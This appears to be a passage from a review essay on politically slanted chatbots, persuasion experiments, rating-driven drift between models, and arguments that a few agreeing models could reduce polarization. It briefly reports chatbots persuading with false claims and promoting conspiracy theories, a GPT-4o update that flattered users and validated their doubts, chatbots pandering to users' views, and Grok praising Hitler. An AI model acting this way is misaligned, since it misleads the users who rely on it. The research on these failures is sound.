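*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) studies these questions in AI using two politically slanted chatbots. Both used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and could search the web. One could draw only on left-leaning outlets such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC, and the other only on right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. Each was also instructed to express the principles of its side, but had to begin with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable and cite one or two independent fact-checking sites where possible.

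Participants rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the headlines were true and half were false, and each half was split evenly between headlines favouring each party. Participants then questioned a bot about each headline for as long as they liked and rated the headline again. In the first study, 412 Americans used one bot for four headlines and the other bot for the rest. In the second, 293 Americans chose one bot and used it for all eight. The researchers didn't tell participants which side each bot favoured but listed some of its news sources, and most people recognised the slant.

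The table shows the average change in trust after each verdict.

| Headline and verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot says true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, bot says false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True headline, bot says unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False headline, bot says false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, bot says true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False headline, bot says unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

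Correct verdicts helped even when they came from the opposing side's bot. For false headlines, the political distance participants felt from the bot made no detectable difference. For true headlines, it mattered only when the headline was unwelcome. For example, liberals' trust in a true headline that favoured Republicans rose less when the bot confirming it seemed very conservative than when it seemed fairly moderate. This effect was small and appeared only in the first study.

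Wrong verdicts also affected trust. For true headlines, a mistake lowered trust about as much as a correct verdict raised it, so a bot that was right only half the time would on average have done no good. The left bot was right about 88% to 91% of the time and the right bot about 80% to 91%, depending on the study and the kind of headline. But both bots had to consult fact-checking sites, which probably made them more accurate, and a company building a partisan model doesn't have to include those sites.

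When participants could choose, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates picked the left bot, while 64.2% of conservatives picked the right one. Liberals were 53 percentage points more likely than conservatives to pick the left bot, compared with party gaps of 10 to 20 points in the experiment with four commercial AI systems. The larger gap makes sense, because the bots differed in little besides their politics and the menu made their sources clear. The result also fits the prediction that people will sort themselves more by politics as models come to seem more different.

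There is weak evidence that choosing a bot widened factual disagreement. At the start of the second study, liberals and conservatives trusted true headlines from reputable news agencies about equally. After seeing correct verdicts from their chosen bots, conservatives trusted these headlines less than liberals did. No such gap appeared in the first study, where everyone used both bots. He and colleagues suggest that conservatives' distrust of fact-checking sites may partly explain such differences. The difference was small, and the two studies had different participants, so choice may not have caused it.

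The experiment is a better test of whether people accept facts from a messenger on the other side than of what happens when models disagree, because both bots usually gave the same, correct verdict and differed in the slant of their sources and wording. Participants rated each headline again right after the conversation, so the results don't show whether the changes lasted. Seeing the same rating scale before and after may also have led some people to change their ratings to show that they had taken the bot's point.

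### Chatbots that try to persuade

In other experiments, researchers have told chatbots to change people's minds. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, which is more than political advertisements usually achieve. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters about 10 points. The models persuaded mainly by offering factual claims and evidence, some of which were false. In all three countries, the models that argued for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims.

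In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims per conversation, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

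This is worrying for the same reason as partisan filtering of coverage. If chatbots persuade by supplying factual claims, people who talk to opposing chatbots will come away with different factual beliefs as well as different opinions, and some of those beliefs will be false. Personalization added little, so a model doesn't need to know much about its users to influence them.

A 2026 follow-up by Thomas Costello and colleagues, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tested whether chatbots are better at promoting true beliefs than false ones. Participants discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for it or against it. The model was about as effective at increasing belief as at reducing it, with or without its usual safeguards. But when the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much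 worse at promoting conspiracy theories. A later conversation that corrected the claims reversed the new beliefs.

Together with the study by He and colleagues, this gives some support to both sides of the argument about variety. People believe a chatbot whether it is right or wrong, so a slanted model can mislead them. Another model can still correct them if they talk to it. Costello and colleagues arranged the correction themselves, but a user satisfied with one chatbot's answer has little reason to ask another.

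All these experiments may overstate the effect of ordinary use. The participants agreed to discuss politics at length with a model that was trying to persuade them. A slanted chatbot that answers a passing question about tariffs has a weaker effect, if only because the conversation is shorter and the user may not be thinking about politics. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, because most people consume little political news and lasting changes in public opinion are hard to achieve. The main risks it identifies are that AI makes propaganda cheaper for groups with few resources and that governments may build their preferred narratives into models.

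### Months with one slanted model

The chatbot experiments lasted minutes, with follow-ups of weeks at most, while the strongest evidence about Fox News covers years. Nobody has yet published a trial that assigns people to differently slanted models for several months and tests their factual beliefs, so it is hard to know whether small effects build up with repeated use, as in Martin and Yurukoglu's model of television, or fade between conversations.

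The effect on society would also depend on how many people choose the model that shares their politics. Suppose a left-leaning model lowers its users' estimate of some figure by 1 point and a right-leaning model raises it by 1 point. If everyone used their own side's model, the gap between the parties would grow by 2 points. If only 60% of each party did and the other 40% used the opposing side's model, each party's average would move by 0.2 points and the gap would grow by 0.4.

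| Share of each party using its own side's model | Growth in the gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.4 points |
| 80% | 1.2 points |
| 100% | 2 points |

The 60% row roughly matches the paid task in the experiment with commercial AI systems. Based on the choices in He and colleagues' second study, the growth would be a little over 1 point. Both the sorting and the 1-point effect could increase over time if users come to trust a model they have found useful.

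Television is an imperfect guide to either number. A Fox viewer sees whatever the channel chooses to cover, for hours at a time, while a chatbot's user picks the questions and asks about politics only occasionally. A chatbot can't easily hide a subject from someone who asks about it, though it can leave facts out of the answer. Unlike a television presenter, it can also respond to each doubt the user raises.

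A useful trial could copy Levy's design. Researchers would offer people free subscriptions to a left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral version of the same model, to keep quality constant, while a control group kept whatever they already used. They would test factual knowledge on subjects where the versions differ, and whether participants still accept corrections from other sources, since the change in media trust lasted longest in the home-page experiment. They would have to keep testing after the subscriptions ended, because the CNN viewers' beliefs were quite different three days and two months after the payments stopped.

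## How separate audiences can push models apart

The experiments on slanted sources treated each source's slant as fixed, but a chatbot's slant can change because companies keep retraining their models, partly on ratings from their own users. If mostly Democrats rate one company's model and mostly Republicans rate another's, the two models could drift in opposite directions without either company intending it. This would support the second premise of the argument against variety, that audiences push models apart.

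Törnberg and colleagues describe how such a drift could feed itself, in a process they call the centrifugal alignment spiral. Politically different users choose different models, each model learns from its own users' ratings, and the wider gap between the models gives people more reason to choose by politics next time. The loop needs three conditions:

1. People's politics affect which model they choose.
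2. Ratings from politically different audiences make models differ lastingly, and on more than the exact questions that people rated.
3. Users notice these differences enough to take them into account in later choices.

The experiment in which Democrats and Republicans chose among four AI systems supports the first condition. Törnberg and colleagues tested the second by training models, then simulated what would happen if all three held. They have no direct evidence for the third.

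### Two copies of a model, two audiences

The researchers used three open models of different sizes: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained two copies of each on the 500 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys that most divided Democrats and Republicans. Both copies got the same questions and candidate answers, and only the ratings differed. One copy's ratings came from an audience of 90% simulated Democrats and 10% simulated Republicans, and the other's came from an audience with the reverse split.

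A simulated Democrat preferred whichever answer was most popular among real Democrats in the survey and rejected the least popular one. Training then made the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Afterwards, the researchers asked both copies 160 divisive questions that were not used in training.

| Model | Different answers after strong training | Different answers after gentle training |
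|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | Not tested |

The strong-training figures are averages of five runs. In every run, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were more popular with Democrats on average. If the direction were random, the chance of all five runs of a model having this result would be 1 in 32.

Gentler training, with one pass through the data instead of two and smaller adjustments at each step, nearly removed the effect. How intensively a company trains on ratings may therefore matter as much as who its users are.

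Törnberg and colleagues tested how far the effect spread by leaving one topic at a time out of training and testing the copies only on that topic. The Qwen copies still disagreed on 34% to 40% of the questions, depending on the prompt format, and the average difference was in the expected direction in every run. Qwen seems to have learned which political positions go together, so ratings on some subjects changed its answers on others. Mistral showed a stable effect in the expected direction mainly on the economy and welfare. The GPT-OSS copies often disagreed, but which one sounded more Democratic varied with the topic and the prompt. Some of these tests were small, and the one on foreign policy had only eight usable questions.

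The simulated ratings are probably the least realistic part of the experiment. If 55% of Democrats hold a view and the rest are divided, every simulated Democrat prefers it. Real Democrats disagree with each other, and many people rate an answer for its tone or usefulness. The simulated audiences are also split 90/10, while the larger party gap in the choice experiment corresponds to a split of only about 60/40. Törnberg and colleagues deliberately made the contrast extreme to test whether the mechanism could work at all.

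The survey questions are also mostly about attitudes. The experiment shows that audiences can make models' opinions diverge, but not that the models would give different figures for the unemployment rate.

### Mixing the audiences' ratings

Törnberg and colleagues tested whether pooling ratings would keep models from drifting apart. Using an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, they replaced a growing share of each copy's ratings with ratings from simulated users drawn from the whole survey population.

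| Share of ratings from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Each figure comes from a single training run of one small model, so the exact numbers could easily have been different. Another of the team's tests used the same model, settings and separate audiences as the 0% row but a different random seed, and the copies disagreed on 26.9% of questions instead of 31.9%. Chance variation of that size can't explain a fall to 3.8%. It does weaken the other test's finding that disagreement rose from 20.6% to 26.9% to 32.9% as the number of raters per question increased from 10 to 20 to 50.

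Both copies in the bottom row had the same kind of audience, so their remaining disagreement roughly measures how far two copies drift apart by chance. The main experiment had no such comparison. If chance contributes a similar amount in the larger models, it accounts for little of Qwen's 41% but perhaps a third of Mistral's 12%.

### A simulation of the whole loop

No single training run can show what happens when choosing and retraining alternate many times, so Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models over 100 rounds. Each user and each model has a political position between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Half the users are spread around −0.4 and half around 0.4, while the models start close to 0. In each round, a user gives every model a score:

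score = −α × |x − z|

Here x is the user's position, z is the model's, and α is how strongly users respond to political fit. A user's chance of choosing a model is proportional to e raised to the model's score. If α is 4, a user at 0.4 choosing between models at −0.05 and 0.05 picks the closer one 60% of the time.

Each model then moves to a new position, z′:

z′ = z + η(f − z) − λz

Here f is the average feedback from the model's own users, and η is how strongly the model responds to it. The last term pulls the model back towards a neutral baseline with strength λ. In the main simulation, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01.

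Suppose a model is at 0.05 and its audience is 90% right-leaning and 10% left-leaning. Its feedback averages 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32, so the model moves to 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.27 − 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.063. If the audience stays the same, the model keeps moving until the pull toward the feedback balances the pull toward the centre, at ηf/(η + λ), or about 0.27. If the feedback is instead pooled and averages zero, the model returns to the centre.

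| Round | Learning from its own 90/10 audience | Learning from pooled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.150 | 0.027 |
| 50 | 0.257 | 0.002 |
| In the long run | 0.267 | 0 |

A 60/40 audience would give average feedback of only 0.08, and the model would settle at about 0.07. A round doesn't correspond to any particular length of time, so the simulation can't predict how quickly real models would move.

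### When small differences grow and when they fade

With these settings, a model moves further from the centre only if its audience leans more than 1.2 times as far as the model does, because (η + λ)/η = 1.2. For example, a model at 0.05 moves further out only if its audience averages more than 0.06.

Whether the gap between models grows depends on α, which sets how strongly users favor the model closer to their own views. Suppose there are two models, at −0.05 and 0.05, with half the users at −0.4 and half at 0.4. If α is 4, 60% of each group picks the model on its own side, so the right-hand model's audience averages 0.08 and the gap grows. It would stop growing when the models reached about −0.26 and 0.26, where 89% of each group would use its own side's model. If α is 2, only 55% of each group picks its own side's model at the start, so the right-hand model's audience averages 0.04 and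 the gap fades.

More generally, a small gap between these two models grows only if α is greater than (η + λ)/(0.4η).

| Response to ratings (η) | Pull to the baseline (λ) | α needed for growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.018 (gentle training) | 0.01 | 3.9 |
| 0.05 (main simulation) | 0.01 | 3.0 |
| 0.07 (strongest training) | 0.01 | 2.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 5.0 |

Törnberg and colleagues calculate four possible values of α from the choice experiment. Three are close to 1 or 2, and the fourth is about 4. Their main simulation uses 4, which they acknowledge is near the top of the range. On the evidence so far, the spiral is possible, but fading is at least as likely if political fit is all that matters.

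Habit makes the gap more likely to grow. If people tend to return to the model they used last, those who land on one that suits them leave it less often than those who land on the other, so over time more people end up with a model that suits them. Törnberg and colleagues add a bonus for returning, based on the 71% of participants who went back to a model they had preferred. In the two-model example with α at 2, this bonus would eventually raise the share of people using their own side's model from 55% to 59%, just enough for the gap to grow instead of fading. But some of those participants returned because the model suited their politics, so the bonus partly counts political fit twice.

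In the full simulation, the models' final positions closely followed their small random differences at the start. When the researchers shuffled the feedback, so that each model learned from random users instead of its own, the differences largely disappeared.

### Loyal audiences

Nobody has shown that users would notice the differences the training experiment produced. Törnberg and colleagues suggest a test in which people choose between the two trained copies without knowing which is which. Most people in the study by He and colleagues recognised the bots' slant, but those bots were built to differ. Grok's popularity with Republicans in 2025 showed that a model's reputation can matter more to users than its answers.

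If people choose models by reputation, the models can still move apart, but they no longer spiral. Each model drifts towards its loyal audience and then stops, like the model that settles at 0.27.

Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* that loyalty can also make a model worse. In their theory, each user either goes to a favourite company or picks whichever model is most accurate for them. When at least half of choices are based on loyalty, a model can serve its own users perfectly and everyone else arbitrarily badly, even though one model could have served them all well. The company can't learn from the people its model would serve badly because they don't use it. The proof shows that such markets are possible, but not that they are common.

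Specialisation isn't always harmful. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, find that when users move to the service that suits them best, the only stable outcomes have each group on a single service. They also argue that more services lead to better results for users. Suppose half the users of a music service prefer a tempo they'd rate as 3, and the other half prefer a 7. A single service trained on everyone offers 5, which suits nobody. Two services can offer 3 and 7, which is a clear gain for matters of taste. But if the two groups instead believe that unemployment is 3% and 7%, and the true rate is 5%, the same process gives each group a model that confirms its mistake.

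### What companies do with ratings

User ratings have noticeably changed a leading model at least once. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse. The small group of users who tried the update before its release had liked it, but OpenAI began withdrawing it within days of the release.

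That episode supports only part of the theory. The ratings made the model more agreeable to whoever was using it, but did not obviously move it to the left or right. The simulated raters in the training experiment gave the model no clues about their politics. Real users often reveal theirs in conversation, so a model could learn to adapt to each user instead of shifting as a whole.

Ordinary ratings may also contain little political information. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on the heart emojis that users attached to its chatbot's replies. Only about one message in a thousand got a heart, and hearts were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them, mainly by sounding more cheerful.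 Meta also rewarded helpfulness and safety as judged by expert annotators, and penalised the model for straying from its original behaviour. This penalty works much like λ in the simulation.

Meta also found that its system for predicting heart reactions sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, because people rarely reward a chatbot for saying no. If a company relied heavily on such reactions, its model might become less likely to refuse when users ask whom to vote for.

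The people whose feedback trains a model may differ from its users as a whole. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company may train on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, and that if someone who has opted out rates an answer, it may still use the whole conversation. It doesn't train on business customers' data by default. The ratings used in training therefore come largely from consumers who bother to give them, and if partisans rate political answers more often, the feedback will be more lopsided than the audience.

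Outsiders can't tell how much any of this affects political answers. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the policies of six chatbot developers and found that all six train on users' chats. But *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each disclosed at most 3 of 34 items about how they build their models, a list that includes the main sources of user data. Grok, for example, apparently moved to the right between 2025 and late 2026. Feedback from Republican users or a deliberate decision by xAI could have contributed, and the public evidence doesn't distinguish between them.

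### Pooling, reference data and audits

A company acting on its own could train less heavily on ratings, or check before each release whether a different mix of raters would have changed the model's political answers. It could also balance its feedback. If its audience were split 90/10, counting each rating from the smaller group nine times would bring the average back to the centre. However, the company would have to know or guess its users' politics, and Republicans who choose a model used mostly by Democrats may not be typical Republicans.

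Pooling is harder when the audiences belong to different companies. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference datasets, common evaluation standards, independent audits and publicly run systems for collecting feedback. For example, every company could mix its own ratings with the same set of ratings from a representative sample. If the shared ratings averaged zero and made up half the total, the model with the 90/10 audience would settle at about 0.13 instead of 0.27. In the pooling test, replacing half the ratings also cut disagreement by about half.

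Companies have reasons to refuse, since ratings are valuable and pleasing existing users is profitable. Törnberg and colleagues therefore think governments could help by setting standards that don't require companies to exchange raw data. Audits are probably the easiest place to start, because outsiders can ask successive versions of a model the same questions without the company's help. Audits would show whether the model's answers had changed, but not whether its users had caused the change.

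Narang and colleagues propose that companies also train on the answers of rival models, which would teach them about the people who use those rivals. They prove that this limits the damage from specialisation if the answers come from a good enough source, such as a market leader known to be accurate or a group of rivals most of which perform well. But a model trained this way can also pick up its rivals' mistakes, which would make the models' errors more correlated.

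### Whose preferences define the pool

The political position of pooled feedback still depends on who is in the pool. If companies combined all their ratings, the company with the most users, currently OpenAI, would dominate. If 60% of the raters leaned left, the simulated pool would average −0.08 instead of zero, and every model would settle slightly to the left. A pool that included other countries would have a different centre. Törnberg and colleagues argue that such choices, including when to protect a minority's views from the majority, need public participation and independent oversight.

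An average can also hide one side's dislike of an answer. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans approve of one answer, while 55% of each party approve of another. With equal numbers of raters from each party, both answers score 55%. If 60% of the raters are Democrats, the first answer wins by 62% to 55%. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes defining neutrality as balanced approval from the two sides, and this definition would favour the second answer in both cases. In its survey, the standard answers of every model except Grok got more approval from liberals than from conservatives. People also approved less of answers to politically charged questions than of answers to neutral questions on the same issues, so a model that passes a test with neutral wording may do worse with real users.

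An answer can meet either standard and still be false. If most people in both parties wrongly believed that crime was rising, pooled ratings and balanced approval would both reward models for saying so, and every model would learn the same error. Companies can avoid this on factual questions by grading answers against evidence and using ratings only for matters such as tone and clarity.

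## The case for a few models that agree

Preventing models from drifting apart helps the public only if it is good for the models to agree. Several writers argued in 2026 that it is, because the leading models tell Democrats and Republicans much the same things, and most of those things are true. If so, a few similar models could repair some of the damage these writers blame on social media. Their case is fairly strong on plain facts, but they underestimate how far an owner can change a model's politics.

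### How AI could bring beliefs together

In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews classifies communication technologies by whether they make people's views of reality more or less alike. He thinks the printing press and social media made them less alike and network television made them more alike, and he expects language models to have the same effect as television. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, people on X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not, and that the agent was not justified in using lethal force, which annoyed many conservatives. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

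The philosopher Dan Williams developed the idea in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (2026). He argues that social media shifted influence from experts to the general public and that language models are shifting it back. He calls language models "a technocratising force" (quoted in Roper, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, 2026). The argument has four premises.

1. The leading models learn from much the same text by much the same methods, so they describe the world in similar ways.
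2. Companies profit from models that are accurate and useful, and partisan or false answers put those profits at risk.
3. Owners who want different answers can't easily get them, because the training text keeps pulling the model back towards mainstream opinion.
4. People with different politics ask these models about public affairs and believe at least some of the answers.

If all four hold, different groups' beliefs should move closer to each other and to expert opinion.

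The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* gives several reasons for the first premise. Only the largest companies and states can afford to train a leading model, and their researchers are a few thousand people who move between the same firms. Text from newspapers and academic publishers makes up a much larger share of the training data than of the web. Later training teaches models to follow expert consensus and avoid fringe positions. In a small test, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked three models, one of them Chinese, the same 15 questions and found that they tended to express liberal, secular values even in languages whose typical speakers don't share them.

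Williams supports the second premise by arguing that the companies want to sell expert-level intelligence to everybody and that dangerous falsehoods carry legal and reputational risks. The economics of news supports his argument mainly where customers can check a model's work.

The third premise is based largely on Grok's history. In 2025 xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims and to assume that the media were biased. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI had to reverse many of the changes. The Argument adds that Grok 4 still scored as left-leaning afterwards, and slightly further left than Claude in one analysis.

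Williams also explains why people might believe a chatbot when they ignore experts. As the Ukrainian news site Hvylya summarises, a model can answer each person's particular doubts without getting tired or making them feel inferior. The experiments on fact-checking bots support this, since people's beliefs became more accurate even when a bot's politics differed from their own. But according to another Hvylya article, Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says he believes it mainly because of his own experience with these models.

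### Simulated users in the *Financial Times*

John Burn-Murdoch tried to quantify the idea in his *Financial Times* column *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes that he used data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans. James Rosen-Birch describes the method in a hostile article for the online magazine UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models play users, gave half of them political views taken from survey data, and had them discuss politics with the leading chatbots. He then calculated each simulated user's new position as 80% of the old position plus 20% of the chatbot's. He concluded that chatbots nudge people away from extremes and towards experts' positions.

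Under this formula, two users' views always move closer together if the chatbot's answers to them differ by less than their views do. Suppose two users start 6 points apart, at 2 and 8 on a ten-point scale.

| Chatbot's answers to the two users | Users' new positions | New gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 2.6 and 7.4 | 4.8 |
| 4 and 6 | 2.4 and 7.6 | 5.2 |
| 2 and 8 | 2.0 and 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 and 9 | 1.8 and 8.2 | 6.4 |

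The simulation is therefore evidence of how chatbots answer different people, but not of how much real people change their minds. Burn-Murdoch assumed the 20% shift, citing the British persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Rosen-Birch objects that those chatbots had been told to persuade people, and that the results don't support a 20% shift for everyone.

Rosen-Birch's other objection is that sycophantic chatbots will confirm what people already believe. Matthews says sycophancy gives him the most pause too, though he suspects it leads to delusions only in a minority of users after very long conversations. *AI Pandering* found a milder form of sycophancy that appears quickly. Its simulated users, who had various political outlooks but never stated their ideology, discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with chatbots. In 60% to 90% of the conversations,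 the chatbot moved towards the user's initial view. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

This doesn't refute the convergence argument, because a chatbot can move towards a user's view and still be more moderate than the user, as in the second row of the table. But the averaging formula leaves out the possibility that approval makes people surer of their existing views. *AI Pandering* found the strongest effect for users with extreme views. Among ordinary ChatGPT users, the Algorithms+Elections Project found only a slight tilt towards the user's party. So convergence is more plausible for typical users than for committed partisans, whose beliefs start furthest apart.

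### What three television networks shared

Matthews compares today's AI companies to ABC, CBS and NBC, which dominated American television news from the 1950s until cable spread. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were tuned to one of their newscasts. That share fell to 75% by the mid-1970s.

The networks resembled each other for commercial reasons. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) explains that each wanted the broadest possible audience, which discouraged unusual opinions, and that all three relied on officials and recognised experts. So viewers agreed on many basic facts, but they also shared the officials' blind spots. Vox blames this system for helping the government wage the Vietnam War on false pretences. Daniel Hallin's history of the war's coverage, *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), found that television became much more critical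 only after politicians had divided over it.

Some Americans had little say in what the networks presented as the national consensus. In 1961, CBS parted ways with the correspondent Howard K. Smith after he editorialised in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses in the South. In 1968 the Kerner Commission, a presidential inquiry into urban riots, reported that fewer than 5% of editorial employees in the news business were Black. Matthews adds that the networks could change, and that a few years later Smith could have expressed the same views on air without trouble. But the networks changed after respectable opinion did, and civil rights activists had done much to change that opinion.

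*Media and Polarization* (Campante and Hojman, 2013) compared parts of the country that got television at different times and found that television made members of Congress less ideologically extreme. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) made a similar comparison and found that television reduced turnout and political knowledge. People who got a television read fewer newspapers and listened to less radio, both of which covered local politics more fully. A shared source can therefore moderate politics while leaving people less informed, if it replaces sources that informed them better.

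### What cable did to knowledge and turnout

The political scientist Markus Prior argues that the networks' most important effect was on people who didn't care about politics. Many of them watched the news because nothing else was on at that hour, and they learned something from it. Once they had cable, they could watch a film instead.

In *News vs. Entertainment* (2005), Prior surveyed 2,358 Americans about which kinds of programme they liked and tested their political knowledge. For people with neither cable nor the internet, preferring news or entertainment made little difference to how much they knew. For people with more choice, it mattered a lot, with news fans knowing and voting more and entertainment fans knowing and voting less. This explains how the supply of political information could grow enormously while average knowledge hardly changed. Prior did not randomly assign people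 to get cable, so some of the difference could reflect who chose to buy it.

*Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007) argues that this also made elections more partisan. Suppose 40 of 100 voters are partisans and 60 are moderates with little interest in politics. If half the moderates stop following the news and stop voting, partisans rise from 40% to 57% of voters without anybody changing their mind.

Prior's findings weaken the comparison with AI, because the networks reached people who had no questions about politics, while a chatbot mostly answers what people ask. Someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes and spreadsheets may never see anything about a Senate race. AI summaries in search results reach more people than chatbots do, but people still have to search to see them. A few models that agree could bring Democrats and Republicans who are interested in politics closer together, while doing little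 for the kind of people who learned about politics by accident in the network era.

### Whether media choice caused polarization

The potential benefit of AI reversing the effects of social media depends on how large those effects were. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro published two of the best-known reasons to think those effects were modest. In *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups* (2017), they combined eight measures of polarization, including dislike of the other party and consistency of political views. Their index rose more among Americans over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, although older people were much less likely to use the internet or social media. They estimated that the internet explained only a small share of the increase.

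*Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2024) compared twelve wealthy democracies over four decades. In the United States, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party grew from about 27 points in 1978 to about 56 in 2020 on a 100-point scale, the largest increase of the twelve. Five other countries had smaller increases. Polarization fell in the remaining six, including Germany and Sweden, even though people there also went online.

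There are good replies to both studies. Older Americans watch the most cable news, so the first result might be evidence against blaming the internet but not against blaming media choice, and the research on Fox News shows that a partisan channel can change votes. The internet could also affect people who don't use it, through politicians who compete for attention on social media or television programmes that discuss online arguments. In *The Hostile Audience* (2017), Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar compared places where state laws made it easier or harder to build broadband networks. They found that better broadband access increased both the use of partisan media and hostility towards the other party.

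The international comparison shows that the internet doesn't polarize every country, but it could still polarize some, depending on their parties and media. The United States has two dominant parties and several partisan news channels, while Germany and Sweden have more parties and well-funded public broadcasters. The comparison also measures how people feel about parties, not whether they agree on facts. People could become less hostile toward opposing parties while their beliefs about crime or vaccines moved further apart.

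Media choice was probably a cause of American polarization but not the main one, so AI could reverse only part of it. Williams similarly claims only that AI will strengthen expert opinion "at the margin". Hvylya reports that Williams thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would weaken right-wing populism much more than any change in the information environment would.

### What agreement costs

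Expert opinion can be wrong, and models that follow it will then mislead everyone at once. In March 2020 the World Health Organization announced on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. A few aerosol specialists disagreed, and later evidence supported them. If most people had been asking chatbots trained to follow the leading health authorities, those specialists would have had even more trouble being heard.

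Williams accepts this objection. He compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago, where experts would assemble the facts and explain them to the public. In a third article, Hvylya quotes him as saying that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that AI might reduce the diversity of ideas in society. He replies that people can deal with these problems only once they recognise that AI is a corrective to social media rather than more of the same. That is a reason to describe AI accurately, but it doesn't make the experts' errors easier to find.

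A single owner could also mislead everyone at once. Because ChatGPT dominates the market, a small change in its political answers would reach far more people than a large change in any newspaper's coverage. Grok's praise of Hitler was so extreme that users noticed immediately. A slight change in which studies a model mentions would be much harder to notice, especially without a differently trained model for comparison. Roper also worries about companies altering the evidence itself, and cites a Google test that rewrites the headlines of publishers' articles.

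Governments can pressure a few suppliers more easily than many. In 2025 the White House issued an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that restricts what kinds of models federal agencies may buy. The Argument concedes that shared beliefs need not be true and that a dominant AI could be trained to oppose liberal democracy. It treats control over the models as the open question. A society that depends on a few models that agree has to get that question right, because few independent sources would remain to expose a mistake.

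Dissenters may lose readers even if nobody censors them. The Argument describes a study from early 2026 in which AI summaries raised the share of searches that ended without a click from 54% to 72%. A search page lists a critic's article alongside the official one, so the reader can open either. A summary may reduce the critic's article to half a sentence or leave it out.

AI also makes ideas more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 requests with many good answers and studied more than 70 models. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, nearly all the answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Models from different companies often gave the same idea in similar words.

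Repetitive metaphors do little harm to public knowledge, but models could also repeat the same political arguments. If everyone who asks for objections to a tariff gets the same three, journalists and voters will examine those three thoroughly and may never consider a fourth. *What and Whose Knowledge?* reports that models' factual claims have become more diverse, which gives some reason for optimism.

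The narrowing can also affect values. *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?* argues that a model designed to promote one goal, such as long-term well-being, carries a moral commitment that millions of users absorb without choosing to. It is easier to defend models agreeing about how many people a policy would affect than about whether the policy is fair.

### Informed citizens and organised groups

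The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han make a different objection, which applies even if the models are right. They argue that democracy depends on lasting organisations, such as parties, unions, churches and movements, in which people work out what they want and learn to bargain with others. Someone can have accurate beliefs about a housing bill and still have no way to influence it. Farrell and Han were criticising proposals to use AI in citizens' assemblies, but their argument also applies to hopes that AI will improve democracy by bringing individuals' beliefs together.

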